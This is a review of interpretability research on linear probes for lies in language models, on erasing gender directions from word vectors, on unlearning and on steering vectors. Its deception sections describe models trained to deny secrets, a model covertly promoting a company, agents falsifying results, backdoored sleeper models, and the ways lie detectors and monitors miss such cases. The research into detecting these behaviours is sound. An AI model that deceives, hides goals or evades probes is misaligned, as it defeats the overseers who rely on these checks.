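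In 2023, Marks and Tegmark made transfer the main test. They wrote sets of simple statements about cities, translations and numbers, trained probes on one set, and tested them on the others. They also used a set of texts ending in a likely or an unlikely word to check that their probes weren't just measuring how probable a text was. Shifting activations along the direction they had found changed whether the model treated a statement as true. This is better evidence that the model uses the direction than a probe alone can give.

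### Which kinds of lie does a probe recognise?

Studies of truth and deception probes usually report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth, from definitions ("A triangle has three sides") to fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). Probes for one kind generally worked on the others, but they failed on a test of flattery, in which the team asked the model science questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. When the model switched to the user's answer, the probes scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

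They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instructions and counted as the lie. A probe trained on these examples scored 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. It had largely learned to identify false statements as true.

A single probe trained on all the data worked well everywhere. So when a probe trained on one kind of lie fails on another, the two kinds may still share a direction that the training didn't find. The angle between two probes almost fully predicted whether they transferred (R² of 0.98) when it was adjusted for how much the activations vary in each direction. The ordinary cosine was a much poorer guide (0.56), as it is in any space with a few dominant directions.

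Ying and colleagues then tried steering a smaller Llama model on factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for right answers on average, while the general direction slightly reduced it. They suggest that the general direction may be useful for monitoring but have no causal role in the model's truthfulness. However, the effects were small, and the general direction also contained information about flattery, which may not help with factual questions.

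Other studies agree that models represent deception in more than one way. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) detected deceptive arguments with over 90% accuracy at best, and found between 20 and nearly 100 directions per model that encoded deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier probes raised false alarms on honest replies. One universal probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, but choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. The wording of the instructions used to produce training examples accounted for 71% of the variance in probe performance.

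A probe can also transfer for the wrong reason. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, and the paper concedes that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found signs of the same problem in Llama-3.1-8B, where the directions a probe weighted most heavily appeared to encode surface features of its training set. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe the main directions of variation and pick those that looked relevant to deception in general. In a scenario about insider trading, restricting the probe to these directions closed 78% of the performance gap with a probe trained on the test data, but in one about deliberate underperformance it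 closed only 25%.

### False alarms

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss too many cases to be useful in practice when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that falsify their results under pressure. The AUROC was 0.979, but the probe caught 56.8% of the cases when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

Suppose these rates held for 100,000 messages, of which 100 were deceptive. At the looser threshold, the probe would catch 57 of the 100 and raise 1,998 false alarms. At the stricter one, it would catch 19 and raise 999 false alarms. At either threshold, at least 97% of the alarms would be false.

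A probe's threshold is easy to get wrong. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of prompted lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the test in *Did you lie?* (2026) and got this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens pooled across answers. When they set the threshold from whole-answer scores, the probe caught 73.2%.

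Pooling gives long answers more weight than short ones. For example, if 98 honest answers of 100 tokens all score 0 and two honest answers of two tokens score 5, fewer than one token in a thousand scores 5. A threshold just above 0 therefore looks very safe, but 2% of the answers exceed it.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, then compared two kinds of lie. In the first, a prompt told the model to lie about a trivia question that it could answer. In the second, they had trained models to hold a secret and deny it. One of these models assumed that the user was a woman, chose feminine word endings when it translated her sentences into French, and denied knowing her gender. The researchers kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. They set thresholds on ordinary answers, to give 1% false positives, and measured balanced accuracy,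 the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

On trained lies, Apollo's probe did barely better than chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but its threshold no longer separated the two well. A language model that read the reasoning did best on these lies, at 0.82, partly because the team had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

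Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report the best transfer so far. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations in 28 families, nearly all artificial, in which a lie contradicts something stated earlier. They tested the probes on agents that secretly worked on a second task alongside the user's. On one set of these tests, the probe AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitoring the agent's actions. At a 1% false positive rate, a probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than a monitor based on another large model, Kimi K3. But the team set each threshold using the honest steps of the test itself. In real use, the threshold has to be chosen beforehand, and Cooney's results show that such a threshold can work very badly.

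Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of the models with trained secrets from Cooney's project and one of their own. For five of the eight, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. The median was 0.908, but a much simpler method, which asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", had a median of 0.913.

Their own model secretly promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers and behaved normally with users on the free tier. When business customers asked about its goal, it denied having one, and the probe caught 94% of these denials at a 2% false positive rate. The probe caught 2% of the model's denials to free users. The team suggests that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it is serving free users, so its denial to them isn't a lie.

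That may be right, but the example shows how much depends on knowing what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have acquired a reflex, with no intention of misleading her. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions, and some prompts seem to change what a model believes. When Cooney's team had an AI model check the labels in one popular dataset of lies, its answers differed from 34% of them. On such data, both a probe's apparent errors and its apparent successes could be due to wrong labels.

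### Have the 2019 controls survived?

Some researchers still routinely run control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each word a random tag, as Hewitt and Liang did. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when copied into another run. Activations from early steps help more often than those from late steps, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

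Among the deception studies, by contrast, neither Cooney's paper nor Ying's cites Hewitt and Liang, and neither reports a control task or an untrained network in its main experiments. Ying and colleagues do cite Belinkov's review, so they knew about the controls. The main text of *Telling FIBS* and the probe results in *AgentDecept* also lack these controls. *Rift* controls for answer length but reports no random-label score for its results across topics. The abstracts by Boxo, Natarajan, and Yoo and Skapars don't mention random labels or untrained networks, though abstracts often leave out controls. Saphra and Wiegreffe had warned in 2024 that the newer linear probes inherit many of the old criticisms.

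How much this matters depends on the test. A probe that has memorised its training examples shouldn't do well on a completely different kind of lie, so testing on new settings checks much of what a control task would. But it can't replace a control task when the training and test data share a template, as in *Rift*. Giving each template a random label would show how easily the probe can recognise templates.

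A control would also help interpret the most striking experiment in *Telling FIBS*. Two models each deny having the same hidden goal in transcripts with the same structure, but only one of them is lying, and the probe separates them with an AUROC of 0.995. The words can't reveal which one is lying, but the models had different training, so their activations may differ for reasons unrelated to lying. Training the same kind of probe many times on shuffled labels would show how often a meaningless probe separates the two models equally well.

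### When prediction is enough

A probe that reliably flags dangerous behaviour is useful as a monitor even if the model never uses the direction it reads, just as a blood test can reveal a disease by measuring a substance that doesn't cause it. Barez and colleagues defend detection on these grounds, although their table of inappropriate uses includes evaluating safety from probing results.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models with a hidden behaviour that appeared only after a trigger, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. They computed a vector as the difference between the mean activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" and answered "no". This vector distinguished triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, although none of the examples used to compute it contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour. However,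 the activations for triggered and untriggered prompts were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The vector is still useful for detecting triggered prompts, but the result is weak evidence that it represents danger.

Probes also add little computation, since they reuse activations that the model computes anyway, and companies already run them in released products. Cooney and colleagues call this use the "weak hope" for lie detectors, in which a probe is one tool among several and can be valuable even if it detects general misbehaviour instead of lying. Their "strong hope", which they consider well out of reach, is that lie detectors could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that it doesn't believe it has a particular goal.

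Whether the model uses a direction causally still matters somewhat for the weak hope. A probe that relies on a side effect of lying may stop working when the side effect disappears, for instance after further training, while a direction that the model needs to lie should be harder to lose. Testing this would require training models to evade the probes, which Cooney's team didn't do but names as an important next step.

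## Removing a direction: gender bias and later erasure methods

In 2015, Benjamin Schmidt tried to remove gender from word vectors by deleting the direction along which it was thought to lie. Bolukbasi and colleagues independently developed a more careful version in 2016, which became the standard example of "debiasing". In 2019 it also became the standard example of incomplete removal, because it leaves most of the gender information in place.

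### Neutralise and equalise

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* starts from ten pairs of words, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John. Bolukbasi's team took the offset of each pair in Google's word2vec vectors and computed the direction g that best fitted all ten. The offsets weren't parallel, partly because words have other uses (as in "man the station"), but g explained most of the variation among them.

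The dot product w · g then gives a gender score for any word w. With the she − he offset as g, the most female occupations were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and the most male were maestro, skipper and protégé. The occupations' scores had a correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each one was. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers mention what they find unusual. "Nurse" still scored as female because its vector depends on all the words that appear near it.

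The removal has two steps. For each word that isn't gendered by definition, "neutralise" subtracts the component along g and restores the length to 1:

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

"Equalise" handles pairs that should keep their gender, such as grandmother and grandfather. Average the two vectors, subtract the average's component along g, and call the result ν. Then

new grandmother = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g

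new grandfather = ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

The two words now differ only along g. "Babysit" was originally much closer to "grandmother", but the first step removed its component along g, so it is now equally close to both.

To test the result, the team generated 150 word pairs analogous to she–he and showed each to ten crowd workers. A majority of the workers judged 19% of the pairs to be stereotypes before the removal and 6% after. Scores on two similarity tests and one analogy test changed by at most 0.4 points, so the vectors seemed as useful as before.

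The drop from 19% to 6% is weaker evidence than it looks, because debiasing almost guarantees it. The search scores a pair x–y by the cosine between x − y and she − he. After she and he are equalised, she − he lies along g. Neutral words have no component along g, so any two of them score exactly zero, however stereotyped they are.

The same goes for the best-known example. Before the removal, "he is to doctor as she is to what?" gave "nurse", partly because the rule excludes "doctor" as an answer. Afterwards it gave "physician". But adding she − he now moves "doctor" only along g, which doesn't affect how the neutral words rank, so the answer is the nearest neighbour of "doctor", as in Linzen's "only b" baseline.

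Bolukbasi's team knew that gender could also connect gender-neutral words to each other, and called this indirect bias. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. After they removed the gender direction, "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved up the list of occupations nearest to "softball" and "receptionist" moved down. They called this promising but hard to quantify, and didn't measure it across the vocabulary.

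### An association test

A measure that doesn't rely on analogies soon followed. Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories, such as female names with family words. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced the reaction times with cosines. For a name w, a list of family words and a list of career words, their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) computes

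s(w) = (average cosine of w with the family words) − (average cosine of w with the career words)

and then compares female names with male ones:

d = (average s of the female names − average s of the male names) / (standard deviation of s over all the names)

Shuffling the names between the two groups many times shows how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. Caliskan's team tested vectors trained on ordinary web text and reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had found in people.

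Because of the division, d can be large even when the cosines differ only slightly. If every female name had an s of 0.011 and every male name 0.009, d would be 2, the highest possible value, although the gap is only 0.002. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution for a related reason, citing a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

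### What the other coordinates still held

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) starts from the observation that deleting one direction out of 300 hardly changes how similar most words are to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Two numbers per word are enough to show the problem. Let the first be the gender direction, with positive numbers for female, and let the second reflect other company that the words keep:

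| Word | Before | First coordinate removed |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| receptionist | (1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| captain | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| architect | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) |

All four words now have a gender score of zero, but the sign of the second number still separates "nurse" and "receptionist" from the other two. Restoring each vector's length to 1 strengthens this grouping, since "nurse" and "receptionist" both become (0, 1) and the other two both become (0, −1).

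Gonen and Goldberg looked for this effect in Bolukbasi's vectors and in a version of GloVe that Zhao and colleagues had trained in 2018 to concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which users could then drop. They took the 1,000 words with the most extreme original gender scores, half female and half male, and had a program divide them into two clusters without telling it about gender. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most extreme words and tested it on the other 4,000. These are the percentages that matched the words' original gender:

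| Test | word2vec | Bolukbasi's version | GloVe | Zhao's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Classifier on new words | 98.25 | 88.88 | 98.65 | 96.53 |

The association test still found significant links between names and stereotyped words, such as female names with family and male names with careers, in all three repeated comparisons. For professions, the correlation between a word's original gender score and its number of male-stereotyped neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61 in Bolukbasi's vectors.

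These experiments show that gender information survived the deletion, but they don't show that gender is unusual in this way. The classifier's labels came from the original gender scores, so it was predicting a word's old position along the deleted direction. Gonen and Goldberg didn't repeat the test with another direction, such as hot minus cold. Deleting that one might leave just as much information behind, since the words at either end also appear in different contexts. Even if it did, the claim of debiasing would still fail. Gonen and Goldberg worried about a program that screens job applications and favours men because of words that merely correlate with gender, and such a program could still identify those words.

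If a researcher deletes a direction and then measures the remaining property along that same direction, the removal will always appear to succeed. Testing it requires a method that can use all the information left in the vectors. This limit is known, but the interactive tutorial *Steering Word Embeddings* doesn't apply it. The tutorial repeats Bolukbasi's removal with ten directions instead of one and renames it "steering". Its evidence is that "doctor" leads to "physician" both from man to woman and from woman to man. But deleting the full span of the ten example offsets makes the two words in each example pair identical, which guarantees that result. The tutorial cites a paper on more thorough removal but not Gonen and Goldberg, and it doesn't train a classifier on the vectors afterwards.

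### Removing everything a linear classifier can read

The more thorough method came partly from the critics themselves. Gonen and Goldberg were among the co-authors of *Null It Out* (2020), in which Ravfogel and colleagues let a classifier choose what to delete. Their procedure, iterative nullspace projection, repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Subtract each vector's component along the classifier's weights.
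3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and stop when it can't do better than guessing.

In the four-word example, the first classifier might use the weights (1, 0). The second would then use (0, 1), and deleting that direction too would leave every word at (0, 0), with no gender or other meaning. Real vectors have far more dimensions, but each round still removes one. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that the vectors shrink with every round and would eventually reach zero.

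A better choice of direction can make the repetition unnecessary. In the example, the female words have mean (2, 2) and the male words (−2, −2), so the difference of means is (4, 4). Subtracting each word's component along it gives:

- nurse (1, −1)
- receptionist (−1, 1)
- captain (−1, 1)
- architect (1, −1)

Each female word now coincides with a male one, and the vectors can still distinguish "nurse" from "receptionist". *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on real word vectors. One projection along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of Ravfogel's method, and it changed fewer words' nearest neighbours. The 35 rounds gave better association-test scores, but according to the paper they probably had not removed subtler bias, because most of the extra changes came after linear classifiers could no longer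 detect gender.

Belrose and colleagues then found the smallest possible edit, in *LEACE* (2023). Write δ for the difference of means, μ for the average of all the vectors and Σ for their covariance matrix. For a yes-or-no property, their formula comes down to

new x = x − [δ · Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δ · Σ⁻¹δ] × δ

The fraction measures how far x lies towards one group, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ. The steering formula adds a multiple of the same difference of means, but usually the same multiple for every input. After the edit, the two groups have equal means, so no linear classifier trained by minimising a convex loss, such as that of logistic regression, can do better than one that ignores the vector. Among linear edits of this kind that achieve this, LEACE changes the vectors least in average squared distance. It doesn't require choosing a number of rounds, and its guarantee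 is proven for the data used to compute the edit.

### What equal means leave behind

Suppose that after erasure four female words have the values −1, −1, −1 and 3 along some axis, and four male words are all at 0. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression would learn nothing, but the rule "female if below −0.5" classifies seven of the eight words correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC, which depends on ranking, when the group means are equal. In this example, if the words are ranked from low to high, a random female word comes before a random male one 75% of the time.

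Nonlinear classifiers can recover information that linear ones can't. For example, if the female words are at −3 and 3 and the male ones at −1 and 1, squaring the values separates the groups completely. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was nonlinear too, so LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover the test that exposed the weakness of the 2016 method. *Shielded Representations* trains neural networks to predict the property and moves each vector towards the boundary between the classes the network predicts. This can remove nonlinear information too, but a network trained later may still recover information that the earlier ones didn't.

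Equal overall means can also conceal differences within the groups that matter for a decision. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls this conditional leakage. Imagine eight job applicants with these values after erasure:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | three at 1 | one at 3 |
| Surgeons | one at −3 | three at −1 |

Women and men both average zero. But among the nurses, the man scores 2 higher than the women, and among the surgeons the men also score 2 higher. A program that compares nurses only with nurses can therefore identify gender perfectly. To prevent this, an employer would have to equalise the means within each occupation, which requires gender and occupation labels and enough people in every group.

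### Deleting a property to see whether a model needs it

Erasure also let researchers test whether a model uses a property, which probes alone couldn't do. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues used Ravfogel's method to delete a property such as part of speech from BERT's activations, then checked how much the model's word predictions changed. If the model relies on the property, its predictions should get worse. They found that a probe's high accuracy on a property didn't mean that the model used it. Their paper cites the experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who had shown that networks encode properties useless for their task, so this lesson carried over within months.

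This test also has limits. In the example with four words, removing the difference of means also changed the second coordinate, which held more than gender. If a model's predictions get worse after such an edit, the cause may be the loss of something that correlates with the property. Deleting any direction can make predictions somewhat worse, so the effect has to be larger than that of deleting random directions. If the predictions stay the same, the model may still be using the property in a nonlinear way. Linear erasure is best suited to activations that feed directly into a linear step. Activations in the middle of a transformer still have to pass through many nonlinear layers.

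### Bias scores that don't predict behaviour

People care about debiasing mainly because of what programs do with the vectors. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, compared association-test scores with bias in programs built on the vectors, such as making more errors for one group than for another, across several tasks and languages. The two were positively correlated only in very restricted settings. Otherwise they were often uncorrelated and sometimes negatively correlated. The team still considered the association test a good way to study bias in human texts, but advised against using it to judge a model.

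A later re-analysis narrowed this conclusion. The original comparison had used one set of words for the association test and another for the programs, so it may have compared two different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) took both sets of words from the same source. The association scores then correlated moderately to highly with bias in coreference (deciding whom a word like "she" refers to), but little or not at all with bias in hate speech detection. When the association score was zero, the coreference programs still did better on stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

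Language models show the same sensitivity to the choice of data. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a measure of bias in a model's internal representations correlated strongly with its behaviour when both were measured on the same dataset, but the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the researchers computed the internal measure on a different one. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) still finds no reliable link between a model's associations and its decisions. An internal score can therefore help find a problem, but confirming a fix requires testing the model's behaviour.

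### Steering features for social bias

Researchers now apply Bolukbasi's idea inside language models. In *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) extract a gender vector without labelled data and use projection to control how strongly the activations express it. They report that this reduces gender bias in the model's predictions, so their evidence covers behaviour as well as geometry.

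In *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), Anthropic tested a different approach on Claude 3 Sonnet. The team took 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias or political views, added each one to the model's activations at strengths from −20 to 20, and gave the model multiple-choice questions on bias, politics and general knowledge. Knowledge scores changed little between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range for all 29 features.

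Within that range, turning up a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without reducing accuracy. Turning up a feature for neutrality lowered the scores in all nine categories of bias but slightly reduced accuracy.

Another feature, active in discussions of gender bias, raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13% as its steering strength went from −5 to 5. A feature for opposition to abortion changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9. Anthropic concluded that the texts in which a feature is active don't reliably predict the effect of steering with it.

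This is close to what Goldfarb-Tarrant's team had found about association scores. The post doesn't mention the debiasing of word vectors, so Anthropic appears to have rediscovered the lesson. Anthropic did run the necessary check by measuring the model's answers on topics where no change was intended.

It is less clear how much weight a single side effect deserves. There are 319 combinations of the 29 features and 11 types of bias, and the team estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. The main post includes no comparison with random directions, which would show how large such shifts are when the vector has no particular meaning. In a preliminary comparison on the political questions, changing the prompt had an effect about as strong and specific as that of steering.

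Later results have also been mixed. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that feature steering lowered a smaller model's scores on factual recall and reasoning. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) concluded that autoencoder features may help identify where a clinical model relies on race, but that steering with them did little to reduce the bias in realistic tasks. As with the gender direction in 2016, a direction can be useful for detecting a bias even when it is not effective for removing it.

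### Hidden or removed knowledge

Gonen and Goldberg asked whether debiasing methods removed gender bias or only hid it. A similar question has come up in research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose specific knowledge, such as private data or dangerous technical information. Developers usually judge success by the model's answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods only appear to remove knowledge, suppressing it in the output while it remains in the activations. It notes that methods based on steering or autoencoders typically assume the information is concentrated in a few directions or neurons. Bolukbasi's team made the same assumption about gender.

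In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget material about cybersecurity. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The figures below come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on a standard multiple-choice test. But when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities that the models gave to the full text of each answer, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had been able to answer before unlearning.

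Ranking four answers is a weak test of knowledge on its own, since general understanding or the wording of the options could favour the right one. Deeb and Roger had proposed a stricter test in 2024. They retrained an unlearned model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then tested it on others that nobody could infer from the first set. If the model can answer questions about the second set again, the information must still have been in the weights. According to the same news report, accuracy recovered to 88% of its original level. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues for this standard because a model that only resists today's prompts may still reveal the information in response to a new prompt. The test resembles the one from 2019, in which a classifier learned gender from 1,000 words and then recognised it in 4,000 others.

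Several groups now routinely test whether removed information can be recovered, which applies the lesson of 2019, whether or not they took it from word vectors. In a controlled study, Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) also found that some knowledge that looks forgotten on standard tests can be recovered by changing the questions and prompts.

One response is to plan the removal before training starts. Anthropic's experimental method GRAM directs selected knowledge into a separate module during training, so that developers can delete the module later. In Anthropic's tests, deleting the module worked about as well as never training on the material. Zhao's version of GloVe was an earlier attempt at this strategy. It tried to confine gender to one removable coordinate, but a classifier still recovered gender from the other coordinates 96.5% of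 the time. GRAM's comparison with a model never trained on the material is a much better check than Zhao's gender scores, but it measures how well the models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks. Anthropic hasn't tried the method on its largest models, and warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

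## Adding a direction: what steering experiments show

Erasing a direction tests whether a model needs it, while steering tests whether adding more of it is enough to change the model's behavior. Activation addition, which Turner and colleagues posted in 2023, derives the vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Nina Rimsky, Turner and others then replaced the pair with a large set of multiple-choice questions. Their version, contrastive activation addition (CAA), is now the usual starting point for research on steering.

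### Averaging over questions

Suppose you want a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Each question has two answers, (A) and (B), one of which is sycophantic. You run the model on the question twice, once ending in the letter of the sycophantic answer and once in the other letter, and record the activation at the letter each time. The steering vector is the average difference:

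v = average of [h(question + sycophantic letter) − h(question + other letter)]

The question is the same in both runs, so its topic cancels. The letter doesn't cancel within a pair, so researchers randomize which letter goes with the sycophantic answer. If activations had just two numbers, one for sycophancy and one for the letter (positive for A), a question whose sycophantic answer is A might give the difference (1, 2), and one whose sycophantic answer is B would give (1, −2). Averaging over equally many questions of each kind gives (1, 0). If the sycophantic answer were always A, the vector would be (1, 2) and would mostly push the model towards the letter A. White balanced his smiling faces by gender for the same reason.

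### What steering can show that a probe can't

Ravichander and colleagues' probes could detect tense in networks whose task did not require it. Adding a tense vector to such a network should not change its answers.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with similar probe scores responded differently to steering. The researchers had models write stories, and trained probes to predict what type of event would come next, such as a social event, like a change in the relationship between two characters. The probes did slightly better in Google's Gemma than in OLMo, another open model. The researchers then added the probe's direction for social events while the models wrote. At the higher strengths, OLMo's stories contained a larger share of social events, and subtracting the direction gave a smaller share. Gemma showed no comparable control in a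 pilot with 30 stories per condition, a difference that the probe scores didn't predict. A different layer or strength might have worked in Gemma, so the failure doesn't prove that the direction has no effect there.

A successful intervention shows that the later layers respond to the vector, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour this way. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared a model's activations under steering with its activations when the prompt asks for the same behaviour. An instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas most steering methods add the same vector at every token. The single-layer steering methods moved activations at the intervention layer further from the prompted ones than they were without steering. In later layers, the steered activations moved closer to the prompted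 ones again.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat with 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality and attitudes. For each question, they measured the model's preference for the target answer as the difference between the two answers' logits (the scores a model converts into probabilities). They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The line's slope is the steerability, and a negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the target answer.

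Slopes varied widely within every set of questions, and in several sets almost half of the questions had negative slopes. Averaging hides the negative slopes. If six questions out of ten have a slope of 3 and four have a slope of −2, the average is 1, and the vector seems to work.

The letter of the target answer still affected steering, even though Tan's team had balanced the letters. In a set of questions about accepting correction, the vector worked better when the target answer was B. In one about self-awareness, it worked better when the target was A. Some sets also had "Yes" and "No" as answers, and steering was generally easier towards "Yes". In some sets, these format differences explained much of the variance between questions, while in others most of it remained unexplained. Balancing keeps the letter out of the vector, but the model can still respond to the same vector more strongly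 when the answer is A. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter wouldn't remove this bias either, because it affects how much steering changes the answer rather than which answer the model prefers before steering.

Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts by adding instructions for or against the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to keep working on the changed ones, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts, which is a problem for using steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

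### When the differences disagree

Rogers's team had seen a similar inconsistency in word vectors, where only one of ten example pairs for the prefix "re-" led from "marry" to "remarry". Braun studied what causes the inconsistency in CAA, using 36 of these question sets and Llama-2-7b-Chat. His thesis measures directional agreement, the average cosine between each training question's difference and the steering vector.

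Two behaviours can have the same steering vector even when the differences from their training questions agree to very different degrees. Suppose half the training questions for the first behaviour give the difference (2, 1) and half give (2, −1). The average is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.89 with it. If half the questions for the second behaviour give (2, 3) and half give (2, −3), the average is still (2, 0), but the cosines are only 0.55. Adding (2, 0) reproduces most of the difference between the answers for the first behaviour and much less of it for the second.

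Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the vector. Researchers can compute both measures from the training data before steering. A shorter version, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reports both results.

Fournier's team had asked much the same question about word vectors in 2020, when they measured how closely the offsets for one relation lined up. In both cases, the mean difference can look reasonable even when the individual differences point in many directions.

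Braun concludes that steering fails when a model doesn't represent a behaviour as one direction. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation between the agreement and the success of steering, and badly written questions would also lower both. Tan's team had listed poor data as one possible reason why some behaviours were hard to steer.

Geometry is less useful for predicting which individual inputs will respond to steering. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) computed a difference vector for each test input and checked whether pairs with similar vectors also needed similar steering strengths before a concept appeared in the output. It found almost no correlation (−0.03).

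### Steering against simply asking

Few early papers compared steering with simply telling the model what to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, ran that comparison for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

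3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero. For the steering methods, the team picked the best of 14 strengths for each concept on half of the instructions and scored the other half. They also tested how well each method could detect the concept in a text:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
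| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, trained edits to activations | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA, a light form of finetuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
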